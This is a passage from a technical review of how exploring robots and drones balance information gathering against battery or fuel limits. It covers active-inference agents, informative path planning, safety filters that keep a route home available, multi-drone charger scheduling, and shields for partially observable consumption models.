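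Their example is a game with three levers. The left and right levers raise or lower the player's winnings, but the player doesn't know which does which and can't switch after choosing one. The middle lever pays nothing but reveals the answer. The simpler agent pulls the middle lever because it is informative. The recursive agent also takes into account that it will then be able to choose the winning lever. This lookahead can identify how much an observation will actually save, but the score still includes the information term, so the agent still has an incentive to gather useless facts. The planner also has to search a tree of possible beliefs, which it keeps manageable by ignoring improbable branches, including some in which an agent with a limited battery runs out of power.

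### Preferences that depend on a correct model

The closest equivalent to a fuel level in this literature is an agent's satiety, or how full it is. In *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference*, Albarracin, Hipolito and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent in a room with food. Food and satiety each had three levels. At each step the agent either ate, which lowered the food level and raised its satiety, or abstained, which did the reverse. The agent strongly preferred being full but had no preference about how much food was left. It planned three steps ahead in runs of 10 steps.

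An agent that could not correct its model of how eating affected its surroundings starved. In some runs it hardly ate, and in others it ate everything and had nothing left. An agent that started with random beliefs about the consequences of its actions but could update them learned to alternate between eating and abstaining. After an initial learning phase, it consistently survived all 10 steps. When the agent planned only one step ahead and could not learn, it died almost immediately. It did better when it could learn, but it acted erratically and could not survive for very long.

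Both kinds of agent preferred being full, but that preference alone wasn't enough to protect either. The agent learned partly by starving in early runs and starting again, which a drone can't do. In another test, Albarracin and colleagues gave the agent false beliefs held with complete certainty, setting the probabilities to 0 or 1. It ate at every step until it starved, and under some conditions it couldn't correct this by learning. Food in this model is simpler than fuel, because the agent never has to travel to reach it.

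Misplaced certainty causes a similar failure in driving. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a study by the driverless-car company Waymo and two universities, used expected free energy to model how human drivers handle uncertainty. The simulated driver approaches a parked vehicle that may be hiding a pedestrian. It prefers to drive at the speed limit of 10 metres per second, accelerate and brake gently, and stay near the middle of its lane. Every 0.2 seconds, it compares possible manoeuvres over the next 4 seconds.

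When the driver believed there was a 20 percent chance of a pedestrian, it slowed down until it could see behind the obstacle and then sped up. When it could also steer, it moved left to get a better view and found out whether anyone was there after about 2 seconds instead of 3. But when Engström and colleagues made it falsely certain that nobody was there, it kept its speed and drove straight on. It expected to learn nothing by looking, so the information term did not reward checking.

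The driver has both a finite preference and an absolute one. Its preference for speed is a bell curve centred on 10 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty per time step is half a nat at 9 metres per second and 2 nats at 8. The driver can therefore give up some speed for a better view. Its preference for avoiding a conflict with the pedestrian is absolute, so it isn't supposed to give up the pedestrian's safety for any gain.

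Engström and colleagues say that goals and information can be measured in the same units, which allows an optimal balance between them. Their figures raise doubts about the relative weight of the two. Positions with a view behind the obstacle scored about 75 units more for information than positions without one. Yet a 20 percent belief contains only 0.50 nats of uncertainty, and counting that at all 20 steps of the planning window gives 10 nats at most. They estimated the information term by fitting a smooth curve to simulated observations, which probably inflated it. An agent that overvalued information by that much would also use too much fuel to get it. The plots also show single runs, none of which contained a pedestrian.

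### A gatekeeper on the highway

Walters and colleagues move the score out of the agent and into a gatekeeper, a separate program that holds the stakeholders' preferences and can change how the vehicle drives. The vehicle has no access to those preferences, which is meant to make them harder to game. The researchers tested this on a simulated highway with 24 vehicles. Twelve were background traffic, and the other 12 could drive in one of two styles, "Hotshot", which involves tailgating and aggressive lane changes, or "Defensive".

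Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures 10 steps ahead and calculated the expected loss, which combined speed, collisions and closeness to other vehicles. It then averaged its result with its neighbours' results. If the average rose above 2.2, the gatekeeper switched its vehicle to Defensive, and if it fell below 1.8, it switched the vehicle back. The gap between the two thresholds prevented constant switching. Each configuration ran in 1,200 simulated worlds for up to 80 steps.

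With gatekeepers in all 12 vehicles, there were about as many crashes in the first half of the run as in all-Defensive driving, and more later. Around step 25, the average loss was well below that of either all-Defensive or all-Hotshot driving, because the vehicles kept up speed and became cautious only when they needed to. Typically, 10 to 40 percent of them were in Defensive mode. With gatekeepers in only four vehicles, there were slightly but measurably fewer crashes than in all-Hotshot driving.

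The experiment did not test the trade-off between information and fuel. The gatekeepers could observe everything, so Walters and colleagues dropped the information terms, leaving what they describe as ordinary expected utility with a discount for later events. The loss also had no fuel variable. The results support using a separate monitor with simulated lookahead, at least when its simulations are accurate, but they don't show whether its score should reward or penalise uncertainty. A fuel gatekeeper built this way would also need a different trigger, because a threshold on average loss can allow a small chance of running out of fuel.

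### Planning an informative path

Informative path planning usually keeps the travel cost outside the score. If $I(P)$ is the information an agent expects to gather along a path $P$, $c(P)$ is the energy or time the path takes, and $B$ is the budget, the problem is

$$\max_P \; I(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(P) \le B .$$

The designer no longer needs to decide how many nats a unit of charge is worth. The problem is still hard to solve exactly because nearby measurements tend to reveal the same things, so the planner has to compare whole paths instead of adding up the values of individual stops. Planners often simplify this by choosing whichever stop offers the most information per unit of energy, or by subtracting a weighted measure of energy use from the information.

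These rules can lead to very different choices. Suppose a drone has three options, each including the return to its charger, and what it learns from them does not overlap.

| Option | Information | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Look around the charger | 2 bits | 1 unit |
| Short trip | 4 bits | 5 units |
| Long trip | 10 bits | 10 units |

With a budget of 10 units, the best choice is the long trip. A drone that ranks options by information per unit looks around the charger first and then has too little charge left for the long trip. It takes the short trip instead and ends up with 6 bits.

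If the budget is 8 units, the best plan is to look around the charger and then make the short trip, for 6 bits. No weighted sum of information and charge makes the drone choose that plan. If the weight on charge is less than about 0.89 bits per unit, the drone chooses the long trip, which exceeds the budget. Between that weight and 2 bits per unit, it only looks around the charger, and above 2 it does nothing. A planner can check the budget separately and discard the long trip, but then the budget is limiting the use of charge, which the weight was supposed to do.

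Like any cap on consumption, the budget gets the drone back to its charger only if $c(P)$ includes the way home.

### Choosing the cheapest informative target

A drone mapping an unknown building can't list all its paths in advance. It usually flies to a frontier, a boundary between space it knows to be free and space it has not yet seen, then updates its map and chooses another. *EAAE* (Elskamp, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added an energy estimate to this choice. Two routes of equal length can use different amounts of energy because a drone also uses energy to accelerate, turn and climb, but many planners use distance as a proxy for energy.

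Their system groups the frontier into clusters small enough for the drone to see from a single viewpoint. It estimates the information in each cluster by counting its frontier cells, and keeps only the reachable clusters with the highest counts. For each of these, it plans a complete flight, runs it in a physics simulator, and calculates the energy used from the rotor speeds. The drone then goes to the cluster that takes the least energy to reach. Because the system uses information only to shortlist clusters and energy to choose among them, the designer doesn't have to decide how many joules a bit of information is worth.

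Elskamp and colleagues compared this rule with flying to the nearest frontier cluster and flying to the largest one, keeping everything else about the drones the same. They ran each method five times in each of two simulated rooms, one open and one with pillars. Both rooms were a little over 20 metres across at their widest.

| Room | Rule | Energy (kJ) | Time (s) | Remaining map entropy (bits per cell) |
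|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | EAAE | 21.2 | 160.0 | 0.725 |
| Open | Nearest | 30.3 | 182.8 | 0.735 |
| Open | Largest | 22.2 | 178.3 | 0.719 |
| Pillars | EAAE | 45.0 | 353.0 | 0.754 |
| Pillars | Nearest | 57.0 | 321.7 | 0.784 |
| Pillars | Largest | 51.4 | 366.6 | 0.767 |

EAAE used the least energy in both rooms. In the room with pillars, it used 21 percent less than the nearest-frontier rule and 12.5 percent less than the largest-frontier rule. The nearest-frontier drone finished that room sooner, but it drew an average of 168 watts, compared with 134 for EAAE. In the open room, EAAE used only about 5 percent less energy than the largest-frontier rule, which is too small a difference to be sure of from five runs.

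The energy estimate took less than 0.05 seconds per decision, but planning the candidate flights took 1.9 to 3.3 seconds. The drone may also use more energy than predicted, because a second planner changes the route during flight to avoid obstacles. Elskamp and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a real drone or in wind.

EAAE reduces the energy that exploration uses but sets no limit on it. The drone always chooses the informative target that requires the least energy, but nothing stops it from going when even that target would leave it without enough charge to return. Lower consumption delays the point at which this happens, and would leave more charge available if a return rule were added.

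### When the thing being measured does the harm

Some surveys damage the instrument. A robot mapping radiation or a wildfire learns most about the dangerous areas by entering them, and that harm doesn't appear on its battery gauge. Qureshi, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Aware Informative Path Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave three simulated robots 50 steps to map an unknown field on a grid of 40 by 40 cells. The step limit was a hard budget, and the robots could see how much of it remained. Exposure went into a weighted sum, with the reward at each step equal to

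$$R_t = (1-\lambda)\,I_t - \frac{\lambda}{H}\,C_t ,$$

where $I_t$ is the information gained, $C_t$ is the robots' average exposure and $H = 50$. Both totals lie between 0 and 1 over a full run. With $\lambda = 0$ the robots care only about information, and with $\lambda = 1$ only about exposure.

Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five values of $\lambda$ and tested them on 1,000 new maps from each of three families: radar emissions, chemical plumes and wildfires. The comparison methods included a greedy rule that always takes the most informative next step, a rule that takes the step with the lowest predicted exposure, and random movement. These are the results for the radar maps:

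| Method | Information | Exposure | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, λ = 0 | 0.321 | 0.347 | 8.4 |
| Learned, λ = 0.25 | 0.290 | 0.323 | 9.0 |
| Learned, λ = 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.265 | 11.0 |
| Learned, λ = 0.75 | 0.113 | 0.208 | 13.4 |
| Learned, λ = 1 | 0.085 | 0.206 | 13.7 |
| Greedy information | 0.346 | 0.315 | 8.6 |
| Lowest exposure | 0.062 | 0.180 | 13.8 |
| Random | 0.127 | 0.372 | 12.9 |

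Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduced exposure by 41 percent, but the robots then gathered less information than they did when moving at random. With $\lambda = 0$, the learned policy produced the most accurate maps in all three families, even though the greedy rule scored higher on information. The information measure depends only on where the robots take measurements, not on what they find there, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a better map.

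The greedy rule is also a strong competitor, even though it ignores exposure. In all three families, it gathered more information with less exposure than the learned policies with $\lambda$ at 0 or 0.25. On the plume and wildfire maps, it also beat the policy with $\lambda = 0.5$ on both measures. The learned policies produce more accurate maps at low $\lambda$ and can achieve lower exposure at high $\lambda$. However, exposure did not fall steadily as $\lambda$ rose. On the plume maps, raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.5 increased both information and exposure.

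Qureshi and colleagues set no exposure limit so that the robots could enter the most intense areas when the information justified it. This is reasonable when exposure damages a robot gradually. If a single exposure above some level would destroy the robot, the weighted sum has the same weakness as the drone's finite preference against an empty battery, because a sufficiently informative spot can outweigh the loss of the robot.

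## Keeping enough in reserve to get back

Before each exploratory action, an agent can calculate its return threshold, the smallest resource level from which it can still reach safety. It takes the action only if it is sure to be at or above the threshold afterwards. This method is more direct than using a score that weighs information against fuel, which doesn't ensure that the agent turns back in time.

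### The corridor drone reads its gauge

The corridor drone uses at most 2 units per move, so its return threshold at position $x$ is $2x$ units. Looking uses 1 unit, so the drone may look only if it has at least $2x+1$ units. A step outward can use 2 units and also raises the threshold by 2, so the drone needs at least $2x+4$ units to take one.

| Position | Needed to get home | Needed to look | Needed to step outward |
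|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The drone sets out with 10 units. If it meets no gust, it reaches position 2 with 8 units, just enough for another step, and position 3 with 7 units, just enough for a look. It therefore looks at position 3 in $0.9^3 = 72.9$ percent of flights. If a gust hits during the first two moves, which happens in 19 percent of flights, the drone stops at position 2 and looks there. In the other 8.1 percent, the gust comes on the third move, so the drone reaches position 3 with 6 units and has to turn back without looking, though it usually has enough left to look at position 2 on the way home.

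The drone never runs out, because no action it takes can leave it below the threshold. A plan fixed before take-off is equally safe only if it goes no deeper than depth 2. If each flight scores 1 point per position of depth at its deepest look, reading the gauge raises the average from 2 points to 2.72. The fixed plan to depth 3 averages slightly under 3 points but loses about one drone in 790.

The rule also lets the drone use some of its reserve on the way back. After looking at position 3, the drone has 6 units and might need all of them to get home. Each move toward home without a gust leaves it 1 unit above the new threshold, enough for another look.

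### A filter between the explorer and the battery

A real aircraft banks, accelerates and drifts, so its return thresholds can't be listed in a four-row table. In *Eclares*, Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) use simulation to check whether the aircraft can still get home. A planner first generates an exploratory path without accounting for energy. A separate filter called eware ("energy-aware") then determines how much of that path the aircraft may fly. The researchers separated the two steps because adding the battery limit to the path optimisation would have made it hard to guarantee that the solver finds a valid path.

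The planner uses ergodic search, which looks for a path that spends time in each part of an area in proportion to a target map. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) explains ergodicity as agreement between averages over time along a path and averages over space. This is different from the sense of ergodicity that means being able to recover from any mistake.

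Eclares bases its target map on clarity, which measures how well a quantity such as water salinity is known at a given spot, from 0 (unknown) to 1 (known exactly). Clarity rises while the drone measures a spot and falls afterwards if the quantity keeps changing at random. The planner gives each spot a share of time proportional to how long the drone would have to observe it to reach a chosen clarity, and it computes a new path every 30 seconds.

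The filter runs every 2 seconds:

1. It takes the next 2 seconds of the exploratory path.
2. It plans a 10-second flight from the end of that piece to the charger.
3. It simulates the drone and its battery over all 12 seconds.
4. If the charge never falls below zero and the drone ends at the charger, the filter commits to this new plan. Otherwise the drone carries on with the last plan the filter committed to.

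The exploratory part of a plan lasts exactly as long as the interval between checks, so the drone starts the homeward part only when the next check fails.

Naveed and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor monitoring a 20-metre by 20-metre square. With the filter, the drone got back to its charger with 3 percent of its charge left, give or take 1 percent, although the rule would have let it arrive with none. Without the filter, it followed the exploratory path until its battery ran out and it crashed. More frequent checks would reduce the unused charge but need more computing. Each check took 30 milliseconds on average, so a drone that checks every 2 seconds spends about 1.5 percent of its time checking.

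The planner also gathered information well. Where the measured quantity didn't change, the drone brought almost the whole area up to its target clarity within 780 seconds, faster than a drone that gave every spot equal weight. The filter's drawback is that a drone that has to turn back flies straight to the charger, even if a small detour would let it measure something useful.

### Why there is always a way home

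The eware filter adapts a method that Agrawal and two colleagues introduced in *gatekeeper* (2022), which is unrelated to the highway gatekeepers of Walters and colleagues. A short argument by induction explains why the filter works.

Suppose that at one check the drone has enough charge to finish its committed plan, which ends at the charger. If the new plan passes, the simulation has just shown that the drone has enough charge to complete it. If the new plan fails, the drone keeps the old one, whose remaining energy use the earlier simulation already covered. Either way, the drone reaches the next check with a plan it can complete. The first plan passed its check before take-off, so the same holds at every later check.

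The drone never has to find a route home in an emergency, because if the planner crashes or fails to find a route in time, the drone follows its old plan home. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) prove more generally that a system that starts with a valid committed plan always stays safe. A finite simulation is enough to establish this because every plan ends somewhere the system can stay indefinitely, such as on a charger.

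The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The drone knows a route home, and that route stays open. If someone shuts a door on the committed route, the drone no longer has a valid plan. Nor does it have one if it is wrong about its own position.
- The battery lasts at least as long as the simulation predicts. The eware filter simulates each plan once and makes no allowance for wind. A corridor drone that assumed still air could fly to position 5 and have exactly 5 units for the five moves home, and a gust would then leave it short 41 percent of the time.
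- The charger works and is free when the drone arrives.

Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much a filter of this kind can reduce the mission's performance. The drone follows the exploratory path exactly until it turns back, so it loses nothing before then. Its shortfall against the best possible safe plan is therefore at most the penalty for departing from the path after that point. The filter can calculate this bound during the flight, so operators can see how much the safety rule could be holding the drone back.

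How long the filter lets the drone explore also depends on which turning points it tests. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares filters that test a single turning point, one control step ahead, with *gatekeeper*, which searches a range of them starting with the latest. The paper proves that the search leaves the original path unchanged wherever the single test does, and possibly in other situations. eware belongs with the single-test filters because its piece is fixed at 2 seconds.

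Kim and colleagues attribute much of the caution in these filters to judging safety by the backup route instead of the agent's intended path. Suppose the corridor has a second charger at position 5, which the drone can reach on a full battery even with a gust on every move. A filter that checks one move ahead, and considers only the route back to position 0, still stops the drone at position 2 or 3. If the filter also checks a turning point five moves ahead, it lets the drone cross, because the drone will have recharged by then.

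### Several drones and one charger

Two drones can each have a valid plan to reach the same charger at the same moment. Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found this in *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* when they applied the single-drone filter to a team of four, and all four returned at the same time on two occasions.

Their remedy is a spacing rule from an earlier version of the system, *meSch* (2024). A scheduler ranks the drones by remaining flight time, shortest first. A drone with $k$ others ahead of it must satisfy

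$$T_F > T_R + T_E + kT_\delta ,$$

where $T_F$ is its remaining flight time, $T_R$ is the time needed to reach the charger, $T_E$ is the interval between checks, and $T_\delta$ is the gap required between arrivals. If any drone fails the test, the one with the least flight time goes home immediately. If all of them pass, the scheduler checks each drone's energy in much the same way as eware does.

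In the simulations, $T_R$ was 18 seconds and $T_\delta$ was 15. The batteries lost 0.667 percent of their charge per second, so a full charge lasted 150 seconds. With four identical drones and one check per second, the last in the queue needs more than $18 + 1 + 45 = 64$ seconds of flight time. If they all take off together, the scheduler calls the first one back when each has 64 seconds left, and that drone reaches the charger with about 46 seconds unused.

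This loss should occur mainly in the first round. Once the drones have recharged at different times, their remaining flight times are already at least 15 seconds apart, and each can stay out until its battery is nearly empty. In simulations with 30 drones, they returned with about 3 percent of their charge left.

The scheduler needs both the spacing rule and the energy check, as a comparison with four drones shows:

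| Method | Charging visits | Arrivals too close together | Charge below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-drone filter on each drone | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Spacing rule alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Spacing rule and energy check | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The spacing rule also limits how many drones one charger can serve. If every drone starts with flight time $T_F$, the largest safe team is

$$N^* = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{T_F - T_R - T_E}{T_\delta} \right\rfloor .$$

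With the figures above, the limit is nine drones. A team of 30 would need batteries that last at least 454 seconds. These numbers are optimistic because Naveed and colleagues treat recharging as instantaneous, and the 15-second gap only gives one drone time to clear the charger before the next arrives. If recharging took two minutes, the gap would grow to 135 seconds and the limit would fall to one drone. A team like this needs quick battery swaps, several chargers, or somewhere to land and wait.

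The charger in this system can also be a rover, which drives near the centre of the drones' planned paths. Each drone plans to arrive above the rover's predicted position 18 seconds ahead. Because that prediction is uncertain, the drone must arrive with enough extra reserve to fly to the farthest point of a region that contains the rover with 95 percent probability. The reserve doesn't cover the few cases where the rover is farther away than that point. Naveed and colleagues extend the induction argument to the whole team, but they assume that every drone can always compute its route and that a controller can land it from the meeting point.

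A central computer runs the scheduler, so the drones also need a plan for losing contact with it. At every check, the computer sends each drone its place in the queue. If no new message arrives in time, the first drone flies home, the others hover until their turns come, and the rover stops at the expected meeting point. The spacing rule ensures that the hovering drones have enough charge to wait.

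The team tested the system on real quadrotors in an indoor arena with motion-capture cameras, including one test with a moving charger. In tests with three drones, planning and communication took about 0.6 seconds, well within the 1.5 seconds between checks. No drone's charge fell below the minimum, and the drones always kept the required gap between arrivals. The arena had little wind to test the battery model, and the cameras tracked positions very precisely.

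### When the charger is exploring too

A rover that carries a drone's charger can also explore. *Energy-Aware Collaborative Exploration for a UAV-UGV Team* (Er, Juttu and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026) has the drone and the rover explore separately and then meet. The simulated drone can fly for 120 seconds at an average of 0.25 metres per second, which gives it a 30-metre tour. The rover can cover about 20 metres in the same time.

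The planner chooses the meeting point before either vehicle sets off. It considers only informative places that both can reach within 120 seconds, and scores each one as

$$U = S\,e^{-\lambda d},$$

where $S$ is the amount of unexplored space the drone could see from there and $d$ is the distance the rover must drive. It then plans a path for each vehicle that gathers as much information as possible on the way to the meeting point. If no suitable meeting point exists, the drone stays on the rover, which drives towards unexplored space. The tests used $\lambda = 0.001$, so even a 20-metre drive lowered the score by only 2 percent, and information decided almost every choice.

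Er and colleagues compared this with two alternatives in three simulated environments. In the first alternative, based on an earlier method called TERRA, the rover carries the drone to a new spot and waits there while the drone flies. In the second, the drone explores alone from a fixed charger. The table gives the minutes of active exploration needed to map 95 percent of each environment, or the share mapped if the 30-minute mission ended first.

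| Environment | Both explore | Rover waits | Fixed charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 92.8% mapped |
| 2 | 15.5 | 24.2 | 90.3% mapped |
| 3 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |

The fixed charger does badly in the larger environments because the drone has to fly back to it. On a 30-metre tour, the drone can go no more than 15 metres out, and at that distance it spends the whole flight travelling. The drone made about 20 tours in each of the first two environments, compared with eight or nine for the team. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from the moving charger, because the team also has a second explorer, which could enter a tunnel in the first environment that the drone could not.

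Er and colleagues also ran one small test with real robots in a space 6 metres square, with a 45-second flight limit for the drone. The robots mapped more than 95 percent of the space in four tours, and the drone never exceeded its limit.

Their guarantee is weaker than the one behind eware. Before take-off, the planner checks that both vehicles can reach the meeting point in time, assuming deliberately low average speeds, but it has no fallback if the rover gets stuck and the drone is by then too far away to reach it, as may happen. Having the rover wait in place takes longer, but its location is always known. A designer could combine the two methods by rechecking the meeting during the flight and keeping enough charge for the drone to reach the rover wherever it might have stopped.

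### A fixed margin instead of a planned route

Planning and simulating a route home at every check takes computing power, so some systems estimate the reserve from distance alone. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *EARS-Info*, studied teams of simulated robots searching city maps, each a grid of 40 by 40 cells. A robot starts with 100 units of charge and uses 0.55 units to move one cell. Before each action, a safety monitor requires

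$$b \ge 0.55\,d + 5 ,$$

where $b$ is the robot's charge and $d$ is the straight-grid distance from the cell it wants to enter to the nearest base, counting rows plus columns and ignoring obstacles.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues give three reasons why this is not a formal guarantee. The way home around obstacles may be longer than the straight-grid distance. The formula doesn't subtract the energy the robot's next action will use. If no action passes all the checks, the robot stays where it is, which may also break one of the rules.

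The first problem can easily exceed the margin. A robot ten cells from base passes the check with 10.5 units, which is enough for 19 moves. If buildings make the real route 25 cells long, the robot needs 13.75 units and will run out on the way. Unlike eware, the monitor has no stored plan already shown to be feasible. A robot that stays put still uses 0.1 units per step, so waiting leaves it with less energy to get back.

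The newer EARS-Info controller measures the shortest route around obstacles and adds a larger margin. A robot 25 cells from base by that route heads home once its charge falls to 32.3 units, more than twice what the trip requires. This fixes the error in distance, but Mohsenzadegan and colleagues still don't claim that the robot always has a feasible way home, because the old monitor still wraps the new controller.

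No robot under the new controller ran out of charge in 5,600 simulated episodes, but this is almost no evidence for either reserve rule. An episode lasts at most 160 steps, and a robot that moves at every step uses 88 of its 100 units of charge, so it can't run out whichever rule it follows.

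## Blocking actions that could strand an agent unsure of its position

A return threshold is useful only to an agent that knows where it is. Suppose positions 1 and 2 of the corridor look the same, and the drone knows only that it is at one of them. It can still read its battery gauge. Getting home takes up to 2 units from position 1 and up to 4 from position 2, so the drone must keep 4 units to be sure of getting back.

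Ajdarów and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm for consumption models in which the agent cannot observe its state directly. The algorithm computes a shield. Before the agent chooses an action, the shield removes every action that could lead to the agent running out of the resource.

### Where the agent might be

The shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of all states the agent could be in, given everything it has done and observed. It does not use the states' probabilities. Under a sure constraint, a state with a probability of one in a million counts as much as one with a probability of 99 percent.

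After each action, the agent lists every state the action could have led to from any state in the old set, and keeps those that could have produced the new observation. If the action uses 1 unit in one state and 2 in another, the agent can also use the measured drop in battery charge to determine which of them to discard.

Each set has a threshold level. This is the smallest resource level from which an agent that knows only that it is somewhere in the set can avoid exhaustion and reach a goal with probability 1. If even a full battery is not enough, the threshold is infinite. When the goal is simply to get home, the corridor drone needs these amounts before it acts:

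| Action | At position 1 | At position 2 | At 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly home | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Look | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Step outward | 6 | 8 | 8 |

With 7 units, a drone that might be at either position is not allowed to step outward. If it spends 1 unit looking for a marker on the wall and finds that it is at position 1, it has 6 units left and is allowed to step outward.

Here the threshold for the set is the same as for its worst member, because home is in the same direction from both positions. In other cases the set's threshold can be higher. Suppose the drone is one position from a charger but doesn't know whether the charger is to its left or its right. If it knew the direction, it would need only 2 units. A wrong guess uses up to 2 units and leaves the drone two positions away, where it needs up to 4 more, so a guess requires 6. If looking reveals the direction, the drone needs only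 3 units, 1 to look and 2 to fly. With 3, 4 or 5 units, the shield blocks flying in either direction, so the drone's only safe choice is to explore by looking.

### Traps and exact shields

Ajdarów and colleagues define a trap as a set of possible states, together with a resource level, from which no policy can both avoid exhaustion and reach a goal with probability 1. The lost drone is in a trap when it has 2 units left, even if it happens to be facing the charger. An agent can also be in a trap with a full battery, as when a vehicle can always return to one charger but can never get from there to its destination.

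An exact shield meets three conditions: policies that obey it never exhaust the resource, they never enter a trap, and every policy that safely reaches the goal obeys it. The last condition keeps the shield from being stricter than necessary, since a shield that permanently grounded the drone would satisfy the other two.

Ajdarów and colleagues prove that there is only one exact shield for each problem, apart from what it does after the resource has already run out. It allows an action only if every possible outcome leaves the agent at or above the threshold for the new set. Away from a charger, an agent that might be anywhere in the set $B$ therefore needs at least

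$$\tau(B,a) = \max_{s \in B}\ \max_{B'}\ \big[\,c(s,a) + T(B')\,\big]$$

units to take action $a$. Here $c(s,a)$ is what the action uses in state $s$, $B'$ ranges over the sets that could result, and $T(B')$ is the threshold of each. The shield can store these numbers in a table, with one entry for each set and action, however large the battery.

The shield blocks actions that could strand the agent, but the planner has to move the agent toward its goal. A drone that flies back and forth near its charger forever obeys all of the shield's rules, because it could still reach its goal at any point.

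### Working backwards from the chargers

When the agent can see its state, the thresholds come from a calculation that Blahoudek and colleagues set out in 2021. It begins with a threshold of 0 at every charger and infinity everywhere else, then repeatedly updates the other states by

$$T(s) \leftarrow \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \max_{s'} T(s') \Big],$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that the action could lead to. The maximum prepares for the worst outcome, and the minimum selects the action that needs the least charge. In the corridor, this reproduces the drone's thresholds of 2 units per position, up to 10 at position 5. Position 6 would need 12 units, more than the battery holds, so its threshold is infinite.

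If the only way out of a mine shaft takes 25 units of energy and the battery holds 20, a vehicle that recharges at the bottom will never reach another charger. The algorithm therefore stops treating the one in the shaft as a charger. Removing it may make a second charger useless, if the shaft was the only place a vehicle could go from there, so the algorithm recalculates the thresholds and repeats the check until every remaining charger is usable.

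Calculating the charge needed to reach a goal takes one more step, because an action may reach the goal only by luck. The agent needs enough charge to continue towards the goal if the outcome is good and to get back to a charger if it is bad. In the earlier example with a capacity of 20, the agent therefore needs 10 units to gamble. A later round of the calculation lowers the requirement at the work site to 2 units, because the agent can use them to reach the charger, refill, return with 19 and gamble then.

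The algorithm also discards any charger from which the agent has no chance of reaching the goal, even with a full battery. From each remaining charger, the agent has some chance of success and can return for another attempt if it fails. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of ten failures in a row is below 0.1 percent. As the attempts continue, the chance that all of them fail shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

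### Why the same calculation fails for sets

An agent that cannot see its state still knows which set of states it could be in. Ajdarów and colleagues show that treating each set as a state and running the same algorithm does not work directly.

In their counterexample, an agent takes one step and arrives at one of two junctions that look the same. At one junction, the first of its two actions leads to a charger from which it can reach the goal, and the second leads to a charger with no way out. At the other junction, the outcomes are swapped. The two chargers also look the same. Whatever the agent does, it may end up recharging forever at the charger with no way out, so no policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

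The algorithm fails to detect this because of how it represents a path to the goal. Each state in the new model consists of a set and a token, which marks one member of the set as a guess about where the agent is. The token can move only where the agent could have moved from that spot, so it traces a path the agent might take. If an observation rules out the guess, the token becomes blank. But an algorithm designed for visible states treats the token as visible too, although the real agent cannot see it. The algorithm therefore picks one action when the token is at the first junction and the other when it is at the second, and incorrectly classifies the goal as always reachable.

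The repair is to prune the chargers again, this time by sets:

1. The algorithm calculates the threshold for every set and every position of the token, asking only for a positive chance of reaching the goal.
2. It looks for sets of chargers in which at least one position of the token has an infinite threshold. The agent might really be in that position.
3. It stops treating those sets as chargers, wherever the token is.
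4. It recalculates, and stops when there is nothing left to remove.

In the counterexample, the pair of lookalike chargers no longer counts as a charger, and the threshold at the start correctly becomes infinite. After pruning, the thresholds no longer depend on the token. At each remaining charger, an agent can guess at random which state it is in and follow a plan that may reach the goal if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the plan still leads back to a charger, where the agent can guess again.

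The token never affected the guarantee against exhaustion, because in this model an agent uses the same amount of charge wherever the token is. The agent stuck at the wrong charger has plenty of power.

### The price of not seeing the state

When the agent can observe its state, the calculation takes polynomial time. For a model with 100 states, five of them chargers, each pass of the goal calculation needs at most 581 rounds. This bound is the same whether the battery holds 20 units or 20 million, because the battery level is not part of the state.

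When the agent cannot see its state, computation time grows exponentially with the number of states, because $n$ states can form $2^n$ different sets. An underwater vehicle on an 8 by 8 grid has 64 possible positions and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible sets of positions, far too many to list.

Most of these sets may never arise. If the position sensor always reports either the true cell or one directly next to it, each reading leaves at most five possible cells. Five cells form 31 non-empty sets, so at most 1,984 sets can arise across the whole grid. The difficulty therefore depends less on the map's size than on how many cells the agent could confuse with one another.

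The agent must also be able to read its resource level and to recognise chargers and the goal when it reaches them. A vehicle that could mistake an ordinary parking space for a charging bay would need a different model.

### Joining the shield to a search

The shield identifies safe actions but doesn't determine which is best. To choose among them, Ajdarów and colleagues combined it with POMCP, an established planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each real action, POMCP simulates many possible futures and builds a tree of action and observation sequences, favouring branches that have gone well but also trying less-explored ones. When a simulation leaves the tree, it continues with roughly random actions to estimate the cost. POMCP then takes the action with the lowest estimated cost and repeats the process from the new situation.

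Their combined planner, FiPOMDP ("Fuel in POMDPs"), stores the resource level and the set of possible states at every point in the tree. It considers only actions the shield allows, both in its simulations and when making its final choice. Exploring in simulation uses computing time but no fuel.

POMCP estimates state probabilities from a limited number of samples, which can miss a rare state. The shield does not depend on those samples, because FiPOMDP calculates the set of possible states exactly. A poor estimate can therefore make the agent slow or inefficient, but cannot make it run out of fuel or battery power. If only costs within a fixed number of steps count, the probability that FiPOMDP picks an action from an optimal safe policy approaches 1 as the number of simulations grows.

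### Tigers and underwater vehicles

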